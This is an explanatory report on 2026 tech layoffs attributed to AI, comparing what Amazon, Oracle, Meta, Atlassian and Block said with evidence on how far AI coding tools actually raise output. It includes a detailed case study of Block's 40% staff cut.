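# Tech layoffs attributed to AI in 2026: what the companies said and what the evidence shows

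## The layoffs and the claim that AI caused them

Between October 2025 and April 2026, a number of large technology companies cut staff, and several linked the cuts to artificial intelligence (AI). They were referring mostly to generative AI, meaning models that write text and computer code, and "agents", programs that use such models to carry out multi-step tasks. Programmers and office workers spend much of their day on such work, so each announcement raised the question of whether software had begun to take their jobs.

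By August 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers and counts the job cuts employers announce, had linked more than 180,000 corporate job losses since May 2023 to AI. *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (The Irish Times, 2026) puts about 112,000 of those losses in 2026 and calls the evidence patchy. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because of what the terms cover. An *AI-attributed layoff* is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. An *announced job cut* is one an employer says it plans, and may carry out later, in part, or not at all.

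### The main cuts, October 2025 to April 2026

For most of the cuts, the source is the company itself. Amazon published its October memo to staff and another in January (Amazon, 2026). Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, explained its cuts to investors in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, and Atlassian, a Sydney maker of workplace software, put its staff memo online (Atlassian, 2026). Reuters covered Pinterest's announcement in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI* (Singh, 2026), and Bloomberg covered Meta's cuts in *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026).

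Oracle, which sells databases, business software and cloud computing, did not announce the total number of layoffs at the time. Outsiders' information that spring came from The Next Web (2026) and press accounts of the email to staff, such as FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push*.

| Date | Company | Status | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason in brief | Source |
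|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Amazon | Announced | about 14,000 | about 4% of corporate staff | fewer layers, less bureaucracy | Amazon |
| 27 January 2026 | Pinterest | Announced | fewer than 780 | under 15% | move resources to AI roles | Singh |
| 28 January 2026 | Amazon | Announced | about 16,000 | about 5% of corporate staff | fewer layers, less bureaucracy | Amazon |
| 26 February 2026 | Block | Announced | over 4,000 | nearly half | AI tools let a smaller team do more | Block |
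| 5 March 2026 | Oracle | Press report of a plan | "thousands" | not given | in part, roles Oracle expects AI to make redundant | The Next Web |
| 11 March 2026 | Atlassian | Announced | about 1,600 | about 10% | pay for AI and enterprise sales | Atlassian |
| March 2026 | Meta | Press report of a plan | not given | 20% | cost of AI infrastructure | FOX 35 Orlando |
| 31 March 2026 | Oracle | Under way, no total from Oracle | 20,000 to 30,000 (bank's estimate) | about 12% to 19% | "broader organizational change" | The Next Web; FOX 35 Orlando |
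| 23 April 2026 | Meta | Announced, for 20 May | about 8,000 | 10% | efficiency, and to offset other investments | Bloomberg |

Amazon gave no percentages, so those in the table are based on Dabo's (2025) figure of about 350,000 corporate employees. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs* (2026) said the two rounds totaled 10% of the corporate workforce, but 30,000 jobs is closer to 9% of Dabo's figure. The two rounds amount to about 2% of Amazon's total workforce of more than 1.5 million, which includes warehouse employees.

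The Oracle entries show that a press report of layoffs may not give a settled number. On 5 March, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who spoke of cuts in the thousands. Four days later, Fortune (2026) added only that Oracle had disclosed a restructuring plan costing up to $1.6 billion, mainly in severance, with no headcount. Oracle emailed laid-off employees on 31 March, and for many of them that day was their last. The range of 20,000 to 30,000 layoffs is an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen. The share often quoted with it, roughly 18% of 162,000 employees, fits only the upper end.

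A firmer figure came in June, when Oracle (2026) reported about 141,000 full-time employees as of 31 May. Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* compared this with 162,000 a year earlier, a fall of around 13%. That net change also includes hiring and resignations, so it doesn't show how many people Oracle laid off. However, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that severance and other exit costs rose to $1.84 billion in the fiscal year from $374 million in the previous one, which leaves little doubt that the layoffs were large.

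The press reported that Meta planned to cut 20% of its staff, but the company's memo in April announced a 10% cut. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the memo's contents. Meta also gave up filling 6,000 open roles. The larger figure may have been wrong or early, but either way the two rows should not be added together.

### Who named AI, and who did not

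Several rows of the table are not strictly AI-attributed layoffs. In Amazon's January memo, Beth Galetti, the company's head of human resources, gave the same reasons as in October (reducing layers, increasing ownership and removing bureaucracy) and did not mention AI. Retail TouchPoints nevertheless attributed the change to AI in its headline. The October layoffs are harder to classify. Galetti called AI the most transformative technology since the internet in that month's memo and argued that Amazon should be leaner to move quickly. Two days later, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and attributed them to culture, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025).

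Oracle gave employees and investors different explanations for the same layoff. In its email to the people it laid off, it cited a broader organisational change. Nearly three months later, it told investors in its annual report that its adoption of AI had "resulted" in workforce reductions, and also listed management and product changes, performance issues, shifts in strategy and acquisitions.

Executives were already mentioning AI in layoff notices in the first half of 2025, when Fortune (2025) found it in notices from the software companies Workday, Autodesk and CrowdStrike. Autodesk cut 1,350 people, about 9% of its staff, and said this was partly to shift resources and speed up investment in AI. In its letter of February 2026, Block went further and claimed that AI tools have changed how many people a company needs. If companies' explanations changed in early 2026, they probably moved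 towards Block's claim, but a handful of letters is thin evidence for a trend, and Atlassian and Pinterest were still citing investment in AI, as Autodesk had.

### What it would mean for AI to cause a layoff

Whether an employer named AI as a reason for a layoff is a matter of record. Under the counterfactual test, AI caused the layoff only if the employer would have kept those jobs had AI not existed or not improved, regardless of the reason the chief executive gave. Nobody can observe what the employer would have done in that case.

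AI's effect on layoffs is the number that took place minus the number that would have taken place without it. Suppose a firm lays off 1,000 people and attributes all the layoffs to AI. If falling orders would have led it to lay off 700 of them anyway, AI accounts for 300. If it would have laid off all 1,000 anyway, AI accounts for none. The effect can also be negative. If the firm would have laid off 1,200 people without the sales from its AI products, AI saved 200 jobs.

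Whether AI caused a layoff depends on the alternative it is compared with. If AI did not exist at all, Oracle, which is moving from software licences towards cloud infrastructure, might be a different business with a different payroll, so that comparison would reveal little about its layoffs on one day in March. It is usually more informative to ask what would have happened if AI had not improved over the previous year or two. The answer also depends on the period considered. If AI leads a company to cut a post in March that a budget cut would have removed in December, then AI caused the loss of nine months' work but no lasting loss of a job.

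Cases where two causes are each enough to produce a layoff are harder. A company that hired too many people in the pandemic, and that also has a tool able to do their work, might lay off the same people for either reason. They would still lose their jobs if only one of those reasons were removed. The test of whether the layoffs would have happened anyway therefore rules out both causes, which is plainly wrong, since something caused the layoffs. In such a case, AI is better described as sufficient for the layoff but not necessary.

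Nobody can run the test directly, so outsiders look for signs, such as whether the employer can identify the affected work. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data company Lightcast said that a plan for AI-related cuts must name the work that AI changes. This is a sensible minimum, because an employer who cannot name the tasks has given no reason to think that AI does them. Even an employer who names them may have wanted the cut for other reasons.

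Strong profits are limited evidence that AI caused a layoff. Oracle's quarterly net income had risen 95% to $6.13 billion before its March layoffs (The Washington Times, 2026), and Block's gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was up 24% on the year. These results make financial distress an unlikely explanation, but AI is not the only alternative. Profitable companies also close product lines, undo acquisitions and decide that they have too many managers.

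The test should also cover jobs that were never filled. A count of layoffs leaves out Meta's 6,000 unfilled roles, which are close in number to the 8,000 people it planned to lay off.

### Five routes from AI to a layoff

Even a clear yes to the counterfactual question leaves open how AI made the difference. There are at least five things an employer, or a sceptic, may mean:

- *Substitution* takes place when AI tools do work that people did, so that the same output needs fewer people. It is the route most readers have in mind when they hear that AI has cost someone a job, and the one Block claimed.
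- In *self-funding*, a company cuts payroll to free money for AI or another investment, such as data centres, chips or specialists. The people who leave may do work that no AI tool can do, because the company is after their salaries.
- AI can be a *threat to the company's own product*, when customers might use it in place of what the company sells or investors fear that they will. The company then cuts costs much as it would in the face of any strong new competitor.
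- *Expectation* covers managers who cut staff because of what they believe AI will do, before it does it. Jassy had signalled in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink Amazon's workforce, as Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) recalled when the October cuts came.
- AI is an *excuse* when the employer names it as the reason for cuts that it would have made without it. The common name for this is *AI washing*, the charge that Money magazine's *Why AI is being blamed for layoffs that were coming anyway* raised about recent redundancies.

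Only the excuse fails the counterfactual test outright. A layoff by any of the other routes would not have happened, or not at that size, without AI. But only substitution requires that a machine now does the departed person's work. AI can therefore cause a layoff without replacing anyone, and much of the public disagreement comes from people who argue about whether AI caused a layoff as if the question were whether it replaced someone.

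Opinions about AI do not settle which route applies. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) offered three views of AI: as superintelligence, as mostly hype, or as a useful tool. Even if AI is mostly hype, a company can spend far too much on it and lay off people to pay for it. Those layoffs are self-funding, though someone who thinks AI is mostly hype may lean towards the excuse.

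Each explanation should leave different evidence. If AI replaced the workers, output should hold up with the smaller staff. If managers cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work, and they were wrong, they will have to hire again or leave the work undone. If a company cut jobs to pay for AI, its accounts should show payroll falling and AI spending rising, and there is no particular reason for the cuts to fall on the jobs AI does best. It is hardest to establish from outside that AI was an excuse, because that depends on what the managers would have done without it, and they have an interest in which explanation people believe.

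AI can contribute to a single layoff in several ways. Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote that the company was cutting jobs to "self-fund" AI and enterprise sales, and conceded in the same memo that AI changes how many people certain areas need. By then, the company's shares had lost more than half their value since January. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* attributed the selloff to investors' fear that AI agents could make conventional business software obsolete. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) cited both AI and a post-pandemic slowdown as causes. No one outside the company can say how many of the 1,600 job cuts were due to the need to fund investment, changed staffing needs, investor pressure or the slowdown.

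These routes can also interact. A manager who must find savings to pay for data centres will probably look first at jobs where an AI tool seems able to do some of the work. The savings needed then determine how many people are laid off, and the tool influences which ones. If the tool had been worse, a programmer who was laid off might have kept the job, but the company would have cut just as many people.

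## How AI tools could reduce the staff a firm needs

When a firm replaces staff with AI tools, how many people it can do without depends on how good the tools are, not on how much money it needs to free up.

Few AI tools take over a whole job. A coding agent may cut a day of routine programming to an hour, but the programmer still has to attend planning meetings and wait for customers to answer questions. The hours needed for each unit of output therefore fall by less than the speed-up on a single task would suggest. The firm then needs fewer people to produce the same output, but it may keep everyone if it can sell a good deal more.

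### The arithmetic of substitution

Let *s* be the share of staff time that goes on tasks the tool speeds up, *t* the fraction of that time it saves, and *g* the growth in output. Each unit of output now takes 1 − s × t of the hours it took before, and the firm makes 1 + g times as many units. If people work the same hours as before, then:

change in staff = (1 + g)(1 − s × t) − 1

At a firm of 100 people, an AI tool might halve the time needed (t = 0.5) for 40% of the work (s = 0.4), which would save 20% of all hours. If output grows by 10% (g = 0.1), the firm needs 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of its old staff, a cut of 12%. If output grows by 25%, it needs 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the same number of staff as before, and if output grows by more than 25%, it needs to hire.

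The saving cannot exceed s. Even if a tool did its 40% of the work instantly, staff would still have to do the other 60%, so cutting more than 40% of staff would reduce output.

The tool itself causes some of the growth in output. If it cuts the hours needed per unit of output by 20%, the firm lowers its prices by 20%, and customers buy 25% more in response, the firm needs as many staff as before. A firm with a long list of products it has never had the staff to build may also prefer to build them rather than cut jobs.

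The 12% is the reduction from the firm's earlier headcount. If the firm would have hired 10 people without the tool to raise output by 10%, AI accounts for 22 jobs on the counterfactual test: 12 that the firm cut and 10 that it never advertised. The firm could cut the 12 jobs through attrition instead of layoffs if enough people resign in a year and it doesn't replace them.

The formula favors the tool in some ways. It assumes that t already accounts for the new work the tool creates, such as checking its output. It also treats saved hours as if they added up to whole jobs. Sixteen employees who each save half an hour a day free eight hours between them, but the firm still needs all sixteen until someone rearranges the work. The formula also leaves out the cost of the tool.

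### What coding agents could do by late 2026

AI tools had advanced furthest in programming. AI generated 75% of Google's new code by 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Developers saved much less than 75% of their time, however, because they still had to specify, check and correct the code.

*Research acceleration* (2026), from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, examines how often the agents its own researchers use finish tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need for them. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated share was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may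 have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better agents may not account for all of the rise.

AI agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they were 79% for monitoring the training of new models and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

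An agent with a 46% success rate saves less than 46% of a person's time, because someone has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts afresh after each failure. The average task then takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. At March's success rate, the same calculation gives a saving of 6%. Someone who can build on a half-finished attempt will save more, but the example shows how sharply t can change once agents become fairly reliable. The performance of agents in October 2026 is therefore no evidence of how many staff employers could do without when they announced their cuts in April or earlier.

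Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work that month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speedup of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute.

That assessment may soon be out of date. On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a tool may help at every stage of a project without running all of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which tests AI models, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving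 rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The research institute Epoch AI instead studied finished work, using 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of its coding agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's output for the day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates come from AI models, and few workplaces resemble the team that builds the tool, but the result suggests that very large savings occur on some days and are not yet typical.

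### From more code to more software

Measuring programmers' output avoids some of the guesswork about s and t. If output per person rises to k times its old level, a firm can produce the same amount with 1/k of its old staff.

The cleanest evidence is for an older AI tool, an assistant that suggests completions as developers type. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) pooled three experiments in which companies gave the assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Those who had it completed 26% more tasks, equivalent to 21% less time per task. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain in completed tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

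The closest study of agents inside one firm is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized maker of business software from January 2024 to April 2026, the month of Meta's announcement. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer completed in a month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

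The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. To isolate the tools' effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools increased output 1.46 times. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer took up the tools, and most of the gain came with months of further use.

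The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and the most eager adopters were already more productive. When He and colleagues compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, the average effect shrank to between 14% and 18% and was hard to distinguish from zero. They argue, reasonably, that these methods understate a gain that builds up with use, but the range of estimates remains wide.

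Employees do not seem to have gamed the target, for instance by splitting one change into several, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers still regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on tool spending and had many new projects.

This company also used its gains to produce more. Its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while output per developer roughly doubled, which implies that about one and a half times as many people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had written little code before. By this crude measure, g was large enough that the number of programmers rose as the tools improved.

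Pull requests come well before the finished product that customers pay for. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain into later stages of development, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's open code is kept. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Commits, the small batches in which developers save their changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with the first two generations and 180% with all three.

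The table gives the gains from all three generations together. Its last column is calculated as 1 − 1/k and is not a finding of the study.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, per developer | Cut in developers if total output stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
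| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

An executive could quote any of these figures accurately, but a 17-fold increase in lines of code doesn't mean a firm could do the same work with 94% fewer programmers. More code isn't necessarily more finished software, and counts of commits and pull requests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for users, are the closest of the six measures to a finished product. They are still imperfect, because a release may contain more or better features than it used to, in which case 23% is too low.

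The study relies mainly on public code, and Demirer and colleagues note that it leaves out enterprise and internal software, which is what Oracle and Atlassian sell and much of what Amazon's programmers write. Adoption was not random here either. Still, the two studies used very different data, and both suggest that AI greatly increased code output but that the gain shrank as the code moved towards users.

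### Review, testing and deciding what to build

Code goes through several stages before it is useful, and any stage that AI does not speed up will limit the speed of the whole process. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, saw the bottleneck on a small team move from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

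Demirer and colleagues put a number on this. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At zero the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and 0.25 is not far from that. In the standard formula, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, output at a stage is:

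output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code arriving from the previous stage, H is the human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by 26%. The first doubling therefore provides about four-fifths of the possible gain from more code, and raising output by more than 26% requires more or faster human work.

Testing and integration are hardest where there is already a lot of software. A change that works on its own may break something else, and in an old product few people remember which parts depend on each other. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.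 Large established companies have a lot of old code, which is one more reason to doubt that they could match the best results.

Staff also have to decide what is worth building, and writing a feature faster with an agent does not shorten the discussion of whether customers want it. Counts of pull requests omit design, meetings and the training of colleagues. Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a firm cannot count on selling more software just because it produces more.

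These limits can change. The company that He and colleagues studied worked around its shortage of reviewers largely by automating review. The share of pull requests that a human looked at fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. If that holds, review will become another task that AI speeds up, and s will grow. But counting reversals within a few months is a coarse test of quality, and would miss software that still works but has become harder to maintain.

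### Layoffs of 10% and of 40%

Rearranging the formula gives the share of all working hours that AI would have to save to justify a staff cut of a given size.

| Growth in output | Hours AI must save for a 10% cut | Hours AI must save for a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 25% | 28% | 52% |

The AI tools of early 2026 could make up for a 10% staff cut, the size that Atlassian and Meta announced, if output is flat. Each remaining person would have to produce 11% more, which is slightly less than even the lowest of He and colleagues' estimates for developers. If output grows by 10%, each person would have to produce 22% more, which is harder but still below the 30% rise in releases. Substitution could therefore explain a layoff of this size, but that possibility alone is not grounds for attributing a layoff to substitution when the company says it is cutting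 staff to pay for investment.

A firm that cuts 40% of its staff needs 67% more output per remaining employee just to keep its total output level. The raw doubling of pull requests exceeds that, but the more careful estimate of 46% and the rise in releases fall short. Those figures also cover only programmers, while a layoff this large reaches sales, finance, legal and support staff as well. Suppose programmers are half the staff and their output has risen by 46%, so the firm can spare 32% of them, or 16% of its total staff. To reach 40%, it would have to spare nearly half of everyone else, for instance by automating customer service. Block cut nearly half its staff and published its own productivity figures, which would have to show a large enough gain across the whole company to account for the cut.

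OpenAI's researchers might think it attainable. In the company's survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents, according to EconoTimes. Taken literally, that answer makes the agents worth the full 67%. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents make heavy use of some of the best agents in the world. The median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, whereas developers at He and colleagues' company averaged $856 a month on their main coding agent in April.

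A firm can also cut 40% of its staff by producing less. If AI saves 20% of hours and the firm drops a quarter of its output, perhaps by closing product lines, it needs 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of its staff. Closing the same product lines without AI would have eliminated 25 of every 100 jobs, so AI accounts for 15 of the 40 jobs cut. The chief executive can still truthfully say that AI tools made a smaller company possible, and the remaining employees may well use them every day.

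## Block: cutting 4,000 jobs because of AI tools

Block cut about 40% of its staff and gave AI tools as the reason. It is the clearest example, among the companies that laid people off in early 2026, of one claiming to replace workers with AI. Block runs Square, which processes card payments for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money. Each remaining employee would have to produce about two-thirds more to keep output level after the cuts, and Block's executives cited several figures as evidence that they could.

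### From performance reviews to a 40% cut

The first reports described smaller cuts. On 7 February, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that Block was warning hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. Up to 10% of the workforce was at risk, and Block had employed fewer than 11,000 people the previous November. The article linked the cuts to a business overhaul that had begun in 2024 and included bringing Square and Cash App closer together.

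Nineteen days later, on 26 February, Block announced a cut about four times as large, for a different reason. In a letter to shareholders, the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. More than 4,000 would have to leave or enter consultation, the formal talks that some countries require before a dismissal. He wrote that a much smaller team, using the tools Block was building, could "do more and do it better". Block's shares jumped after the announcement.

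Dorsey also told staff that Block was not in trouble. In the same message, quoted in FOX 13 News' *Block layoffs* (2026), he credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". A company can remove layers of management without AI, as Amazon said it was doing, so even by Dorsey's account the tools were only part of the explanation.

It is unclear whether the people Block warned in early February were among the 4,000. If they were, and if Block would have dismissed 10% of its staff after the reviews anyway, AI accounts for at most about 3,000 of the job losses on the counterfactual test.

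Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year, or by February 2027. So far, the other large technology companies have cut much smaller shares of their staff than Block. Of those that announced cuts between October 2025 and April 2026, only Oracle may have cut much more than a tenth.

Laid-off employees received 20 weeks' base salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of health cover and $5,000 towards the transition, according to Estrada (2026) in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Their share awards kept vesting through May, and they could keep their work devices. Kurtenbach (2026) noted in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* that terms might differ outside the United States.

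### What the finance chief offered as evidence

Amrita Ahuja, then Block's finance chief and chief operating officer, made the more detailed case. She told Estrada that the decision had been two years in the making, and she pointed to goose, an AI agent that Block built on large language models. Goose drafts emails and automates routine work, and Block had been using it internally for about 18 months. As an example, Ahuja said that building a model for judging lending risk used to take a full quarter and now took Block's staff a fraction of that time.

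Her main figure, in her prepared remarks for Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, was a 40% increase in "production code shipped per engineer" since September 2025. This is a better measure than the number of lines written because production code runs in the live product, but it still counts code rather than finished releases, which rose far less in the study by Demirer and colleagues.

Like other companies, Block ran into a shortage of reviewers. According to VectorShift's summary of the first-quarter earnings call, management said the surge in AI-written code had made it harder to review and merge changes, but that it had since worked through the problem.

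Even if 40% more code meant 40% more useful work, Block could have cut only 29% of its engineers without reducing its engineering output. It cut about 40% of its entire workforce, including people who write no code, and Ahuja gave no comparable figure for customer service, sales or compliance. Neither she nor Dorsey said which tasks the tools had taken over, which is the minimum that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast would ask of such a plan. Ahuja told Estrada that managers had built their plans from the ground up, without a target percentage from the top. The principles she listed concerned what Block had to protect, such as reliable platforms and legal compliance, not what AI could now do.

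Block probably cut some jobs before its AI tools could do the work. Ahuja said on the earnings call that parts of Block's automation were almost fully in place and others were at an earlier stage. Dorsey wrote that he could have cut gradually "as this shift plays out" but preferred to act at once, according to eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*. Ahuja also acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term, which suggests that AI had not yet taken over everything their former colleagues did.

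### Gross profit per employee

Ahuja told sceptics, "Look at the data", meaning gross profit per employee. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. Block made about $500,000 per employee in 2019, and the figure hardly moved as the staff grew to around 13,000. It climbed to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

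That last doubling follows from the layoff. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% with about 60% of the staff, which would multiply gross profit per employee by about 1.97 (1.18 ÷ 0.6). The table uses rounded staff numbers.

| | Gross profit | Staff | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.36 billion | 10,000 | $1.04 million |
| 2026 target, had there been no layoff | $12.20 billion | 10,000 | $1.22 million |
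| 2026 target, after the layoff | $12.20 billion | 6,000 | $2.03 million |

Business growth adds less than $0.2 million per employee, and the smaller headcount adds the other $0.8 million. The ratio would have doubled even if Block had chosen the 4,000 people at random, provided it still met its target.

Block had also planned most of the growth before the layoff. In November 2025 it told investors to expect $11.98 billion of gross profit in 2026, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* in The Block, an unrelated news site. The February target was less than 2% higher. The $2 million figure therefore reflects the layoff and is not evidence that AI does the work of the people who left.

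### Over-hiring and the earlier layoffs

Critics said instead that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic and was still correcting the mistake. Block had 13,000 employees by late 2023, and Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* quotes Dorsey as writing that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue".

Block had laid off staff in earlier rounds without attributing the cuts to AI. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. In between, it laid off staff at its music service, Tidal, and at TBD, a unit working on decentralised technology. Hays (2024) reported in *Jack Dorsey's Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal* that a further round was due within a week. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) links the restructuring since 2024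 to a lagging share price, and many of the smaller cuts to annual performance.

Dorsey conceded on X that Block had "over-hired during COVID". He blamed this partly on having separate organisations for Square and Cash App, and said the company had corrected it in 2024. He argued that attributing the layoffs to over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity", since Block had also expanded into lending, banking and "buy now, pay later" credit. Ahuja told Estrada, "I don't think this is about bloat."

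Block's gross profit per employee partly supports this reply. By 2025 it was twice the 2019 figure, which predates the pandemic hiring, so the company was not overstaffed by its 2019 standard. But that standard is loose, because inflation accounts for part of the rise and lending can add a lot of gross profit without needing many more staff.

The same history casts some doubt on the AI explanation. Block shed more than 2,000 employees between late 2023 and late 2025, and gross profit per employee rose throughout. Goose came into use only around September 2024, and the 40% gain in code began a year after that. Block had evidently been able to run with fewer people for some time before it credited AI. Either cause alone may well have been enough to eliminate some of the 4,000 jobs.

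Some employees also objected that the tools could not replace the colleagues who had left. Their objection deserves weight because they know the work, though they also had reasons to dislike the layoffs. Block later rehired a handful of people, but this is weaker evidence. Even 40 rehires would be only 1% of the departures, and a company that dismisses thousands of people at once will make some mistakes whatever its reason.

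### Results after the cut

Block's business did well after February. In May, Block (2026) reported that it had beaten its own first-quarter forecasts, and it raised its forecast for gross profit growth for the year to 19%. Second-quarter gross profit was up 25% from a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026). In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22%, to $3.24 billion, and adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out items such as restructuring and legal charges, rose 92%.

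By August, Dorsey was saying that Block developed and shipped products faster than before and that other businesses could copy its approach, Adams reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026). Block has since begun to sell its internal AI tools to other companies through a platform called Builderlab, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), so Dorsey has a commercial interest in persuading them.

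Block's gross profit growth rose from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 24% in the fourth, before the layoff, and has stayed close to that level since. Lending drove much of the acceleration in 2025. Financial Solutions, the category that includes Cash App's loans, accounted for $384 million of the $561 million year-on-year rise in gross profit in the fourth quarter.

Lending was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, when new consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion, but it also brought heavier losses. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) puts losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables at $601.7 million, up 65.6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) therefore overstates lending's contribution when it attributes the jump in adjusted operating income "almost entirely" to lending. The table compares the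 two third quarters in approximate figures, with other costs calculated by subtraction.

| $ million | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 2,660 | 3,240 | +580 |
| Losses on transactions and loans | 360 | 600 | −240 |
| All other costs | 1,820 | 1,720 | +100 |
| Adjusted operating income | 480 | 920 | +440 |

After subtracting the extra losses, growth added about $340 million to profit. Lower costs added the remaining $100 million, while the company grew by more than a fifth.

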